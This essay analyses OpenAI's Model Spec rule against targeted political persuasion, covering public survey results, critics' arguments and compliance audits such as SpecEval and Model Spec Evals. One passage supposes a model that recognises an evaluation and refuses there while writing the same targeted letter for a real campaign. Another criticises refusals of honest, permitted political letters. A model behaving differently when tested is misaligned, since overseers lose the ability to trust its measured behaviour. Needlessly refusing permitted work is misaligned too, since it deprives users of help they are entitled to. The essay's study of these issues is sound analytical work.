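Another reply is that a rule against tailoring blocks something AI has newly made practical. One volunteer could always write a leaflet for the whole town, but no campaign could afford to have somebody write a different letter to every household. AI saves the leaflet writer an afternoon's work, but it makes the individual letters possible. A campaign that can produce them for almost nothing may decide that even a 0.43-point gain is worth having.

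This is a better argument for limits on bulk use than for a rule that also covers a single letter to a neighbour. OpenAI enforces its usage policies against whole accounts, so they are better suited to dealing with a million letters. AI also makes persuasion cheaper to produce when it isn't tailored. No campaign could hire enough elite debaters to talk to every voter, but a general-purpose chatbot can argue with all of them without knowing anyone's age or party.

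The strongest case for caution may be that the evidence on tailoring is getting old. The experiments on personalisation ended in May 2025, and the newest models in them were GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and a version of GPT-4o. The 2026 experiments used later models, but they compared AI with people, not tailored AI with untailored AI. Newer models may be much better at using personal information to persuade. OpenAI could test this by comparing tailored and untailored versions of each new model before release. If the gain from tailoring stayed near half a point, OpenAI would have good grounds for allowing honest tailored messages, which would fit its stated hope of allowing more political content.

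## How the public, critics and compliance tests have judged the rule

In August 2025, OpenAI published a survey of how people want its models to behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. Without reading the Model Spec, each participant ranked four possible answers to each of five to twenty requests from imaginary users and explained the rankings. A model had written three of the answers to represent different opinions about the best reply, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. The researchers based the requests on twelve parts of the February 2025 Spec, including the targeting rule, according to *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by members of the survey team.

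OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking, one of its reasoning models, rank the same answers by applying the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of answers, random guessing would have produced 50% agreement. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

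The 80% agreement figure may be a little too high. OpenAI acknowledges that it had earlier trained the ranking model on human preference data, which probably affected how the model interpreted the Spec. Where the text is vague, the model may have favoured whatever people tend to like, and so agreed with the participants more than the Spec's wording justifies.

Two companies that sell AI services published summaries of the results. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) both report that many participants wanted more tailored political content, and that OpenAI declined because of the risk of large-scale, individualised political targeting. Neither gives a percentage, so it isn't clear whether "many" was a majority. Both also trace the 2025 wording about a "broad audience" to this survey. That wording clarified what the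 rule already allowed and left the restriction in place.

### Why preferences did not settle the matter

OpenAI says the study measured what individuals preferred on specific prompts and did not necessarily account for wider social effects, and it gives targeted political persuasion at scale as an example. Suppose a participant sees a request for a letter to win over a neighbour, and must choose between a good letter and a refusal. The letter is more useful to the person asking, and nothing in the exercise prompts the participant to consider what would happen if every campaign in the country could order a million of them.

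During its internal review, OpenAI also considered whether a model could reliably infer a user's intent. For example, the user who presents himself as a father and asks the model to change his mind may be somebody else. OpenAI concluded that it needed more deliberation and expert input before making larger changes. It had also decided that it would be less likely to adopt proposals to change rules higher in the chain of command, and the targeting rule was then at the highest level.

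The argument about scale is sound, because people can each want something for themselves and still be worse off when everyone has it. But it also counts against OpenAI's own survey design. The company could have told participants about the risk and asked whether they still wanted tailored content. It also had participants rank the answers by their own preference and didn't ask them to imagine being John, who would receive the letter. That may have tilted the results towards tailoring.

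Some of the support for tailored content may have reflected a dislike of curt refusals. OpenAI notes that it generated the baseline answers before its work on safe completion, when the Spec's approved reply to the request about John was still a bare refusal. A participant who ranked a tailored letter above a one-sentence apology might have ranked it below an offer to write a general letter against the mayor.

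The sample for each political request was small. Hitzig and colleagues kept 986 prompts after removing poor-quality material, and about 17 participants contributed to each. Participants also disagreed a good deal. When the researchers scored new answers using criteria that participants had written and rated, a given person preferred the higher-scoring answer only a little over 60% of the time. Only people who could read English took part, and OpenAI did not check with them that its proposed changes matched what they had meant. It published the data, so other researchers can examine how people ranked the answers to targeted political requests.

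### Where the line should fall

Mowshowitz spends only a few sentences on the targeting rule in his long review of the February 2025 Spec. He calls it "a very strange place to draw the line", then says it seems somewhat less strange on reflection, because targeted persuasion is more dangerous, especially when campaigns microtarget at scale.

Mowshowitz also thinks the approved answer in OpenAI's dialogue with the father is fine but seems to contradict the policy. The answer declines to tailor its persuasion, yet it addresses him as a parent with young daughters, and such parents are arguably a demographic group. OpenAI could reply that it restricts tailored persuasion and that the answer only tailors information. That reply is only partly convincing, because in the section on not having an agenda, OpenAI counts selective emphasis as a way of steering people, and choosing which issues to mention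 to a father is a form of emphasis. The contradiction is real but small, and removing it would make the answer less useful to him.

One of Mowshowitz's criticisms of OpenAI's rule against facilitating illicit behaviour applies with more force here. He dislikes the idea that a model might refuse a request it would have granted if the user had worded it less suspiciously. People refused this way learn to hide their purpose and try again. The pensioners' association would learn the same thing if a model declined to write an article "for retirees" and then wrote nearly the same article for a general newspaper. Since October 2025, the model in approved refusals has at least given its reason and offered the untargeted version itself.

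The case for loosening the rule is that ordinary campaigners already tailor their messages. A council candidate talks about pensions at the bowls club and school places at the school gate, and few people would call that manipulation, so it is odd that a model may not help her match her subject to her listeners. A single speech also doesn't raise the worry that AI makes it practical to tailor messages to every household at once.

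Small groups also complain that a ban on AI help hurts them more than it hurts large organizations. A national party can pay a consultant to write messages for Polish parents, while a residents' association has only its volunteers. OpenAI once accepted a similar argument. Its 2023 usage policy made an exception for grassroots advocacy campaigns, but OpenAI had dropped the exception by April 2024.

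Large campaigns might still gain more than small ones if OpenAI lifted the rule, because they already hold the personal data that tailoring requires and can afford to contact far more people. Changing the Model Spec alone would do little for a small campaign. OpenAI's help article on campaigning bars all users from creating individualised or segmented campaign messages for distribution, so the association still couldn't have ChatGPT draft its letters to voters. People writing to one or two people they know would benefit most.

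That suggests drawing the line by quantity, and Mowshowitz proposes something similar for another rule, on requests for private information. He distinguishes questions about one individual from requests for information in bulk, and thinks a model can be more liberal with a detailed question about one person because it takes some effort to ask. On the same principle, a model could write an honest letter to the retired woman about the new bus stop but refuse to write letters to ten thousand pensioners.

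The weakness of this proposal is that a single request often doesn't show how many messages a user is generating. A campaign's software can submit each voter's details separately, and each request will look like one neighbour writing to another. OpenAI would have to catch the campaign by monitoring its account. If it can do that reliably, it has less need for a rule that also stops the neighbour. Otherwise, stopping the campaign means inconveniencing the neighbour too.

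One argument for keeping the rule is that targeted messages are harder for opponents to answer. A rival can read and dispute a leaflet that goes to every home in town, but private letters make this harder. A candidate could promise pensioners that a new bus will stop at the hospital and promise parents that it will run nonstop to the school. Both groups would be pleased, and perhaps nobody would compare the letters until after the vote.

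Doorstep canvassers could always make conflicting promises, and the fault in this example is dishonesty. A rule could forbid that directly, but it would be hard to enforce, because a model writing to a pensioner in one conversation has no record of what the campaign promised a parent in another and can't check whether the promises conflict. This difficulty is a better reason for a broad ban on targeting than the small average gain in persuasion from tailoring, because conflicting promises do harm even if the letters aren't unusually persuasive.

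Critics could also say that the rule is too loose. If a user asks for hundreds of different posts against the mayor, all addressed to the general public, the targeting rule does not require the model to refuse. OpenAI relies on its usage policies to deal with that. A stricter Spec could require models to refuse when a request is plainly for a large batch of political posts, but it could do little about a user who asks for them one at a time. A rule strict enough to stop that user would also stop people who want help with a speech.

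Michael Roe, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks freely available models have made most of the Spec obsolete, because everyone now has a model that will say whatever they ask. Mowshowitz disagrees, saying that people exaggerate how close those models are to the best closed ones, and that a company should want its own models to avoid causing harm whatever else is available. Roe's objection is stronger for political letters than for most of what OpenAI forbids, since a letter to a neighbour doesn't require the most capable model. But many people will use the chatbot they already have, and some will give up if it refuses.

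Mowshowitz has complained most persistently about the Spec's examples. In February 2025, he said the Spec's biggest general flaw was that the right answer in its dialogues was often overdetermined, and he asked for awkward cases that would show where the lines are. In November 2026, he made much the same criticism of the new examples. The Spec has no dialogue about an honest letter to one named person, so two careful readers can disagree about whether a model has broken the targeting rule, which makes compliance harder to measure.

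### Whether models follow the rule

The best-known test predates the rule. When The Washington Post got ChatGPT to produce targeted campaign messages in August 2023, the Model Spec did not exist, and OpenAI's ban was a condition of use for customers. The test therefore doesn't show how well later models follow the targeting rule. Even a new test of the same kind would leave much uncertain because, as GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* points out, outsiders can struggle to tell a one-off failure from a sign of a wider problem.

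A systematic audit is better suited to that question. In *SpecEval*, researchers from Stanford and Virginia Tech tested 16 models against the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They divided OpenAI's April 2025 Spec into 46 statements, one of them about political manipulation, and tested each in four steps:

1. GPT-4.1 invented situations in which the statement would matter and wrote requests to fit them.
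2. The researchers kept 20 requests per statement, chosen to draw out both good and bad answers, and checked a small random sample by hand.
3. Each of the 16 models answered the requests.
4. Three of the 16 models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash) also acted as judges. They read the statement with examples of good and bad behaviour and marked each answer, including their own, as compliant or not. The study's main measure is how well a developer's model does when it judges itself.

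GPT-4.1 complied 79% of the time on average and less often on political manipulation. OpenAI's models did relatively well at presenting a range of political opinions and at refusing without passing judgement. The researchers suggest this may reflect the Spec's emphasis on intellectual freedom. The same emphasis could plausibly make the targeting rule harder to follow, because a model trained to argue any side on request has to recognise the one kind of political argument it should decline.

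The score on political manipulation is imprecise because it rests on only 20 requests. If a model's true compliance rate on the rule were 79%, a test of that size could easily produce any score from 60% to 95% by chance. The researchers also picked requests to provoke some failures, so the results don't measure how often GPT-4.1 broke the rule in ordinary use.

The judges also made mistakes. For emergencies, the Spec told models to give generic advice and a disclaimer. When models explained how to perform CPR, the judges marked them down for being too specific, even though CPR would prevent the harm. *SpecEval* attributes this to judges following the narrow wording of a statement at the expense of its spirit. The targeting rule is open to the same problem. An honest letter to the retired woman about the hospital bus stop would pass if the judge thinks the rule forbids only exploitation, but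 fail if the judge thinks it forbids all targeting. This ambiguity could account for some of GPT-4.1's low score.

OpenAI has since published its own results. In February 2025, when it introduced the targeting rule, OpenAI reported that its models followed the Spec significantly better than its best system of May 2024, and attributed most of the gain to better training. In March 2026 it released a set of tests called Model Spec Evals, which covers as many of the Spec's requirements as possible with a small number of examples. OpenAI gives these overall compliance rates:

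| Model | Overall compliance with the Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Scores have generally risen, though GPT-5.4 Thinking scored slightly below GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI believes the improvement is mostly genuine, and says a small part of it comes from testing older models against newer policies. These percentages aren't comparable with SpecEval's because the tests used different requests, judges and versions of the Spec.

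Results from *Model Spec Evals* also reveal little about political targeting. A sample run in its documentation contains 587 test cases and groups the results into five broad sections, with the targeting rule under "Stay in bounds" alongside the rules on weapons, privacy and self-harm. GPT-4o mini, a small older model, scored 61% on that section, but it could have done so whether it obeyed the targeting rule every time or never. If the 587 cases were spread evenly over the 46 statements that SpecEval counted, each would get about 13, even fewer than SpecEval used. GovAI raises a related concern, that outsiders can't always tell whether a behaviour described in a developer's spec has a matching evaluation.

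A test designed for this rule would need to report separately how often a model writes targeted letters it should refuse and how often it refuses general speeches it should write. If a test had ten forbidden requests and ten permitted ones, a model that wrote everything and a model that refused everything would both comply with the rule half the time, although campaigns would find the first very useful and the second useless.

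The test should also vary the wording. Researchers could request one letter about the bus route for "retirees", the same letter for "people who have given up driving", and a version with no stated reader. If a model refused only the request that named a demographic group, it would be reacting to the phrase rather than following the purpose of the rule. OpenAI would have to say in advance whether an honest letter to either group violates the rule, because otherwise the judges would again have to guess.

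Even a good test of this kind may become less informative as models improve. GovAI warns that models more aware of their situation could be harder to test, and suggests that monitoring after release could help. A model that recognised the bus-route letter as part of an experiment might refuse to write it in the test but write it for a real campaign. OpenAI is in the best position to check, because it can compare what its models write for customers with what they write in tests.
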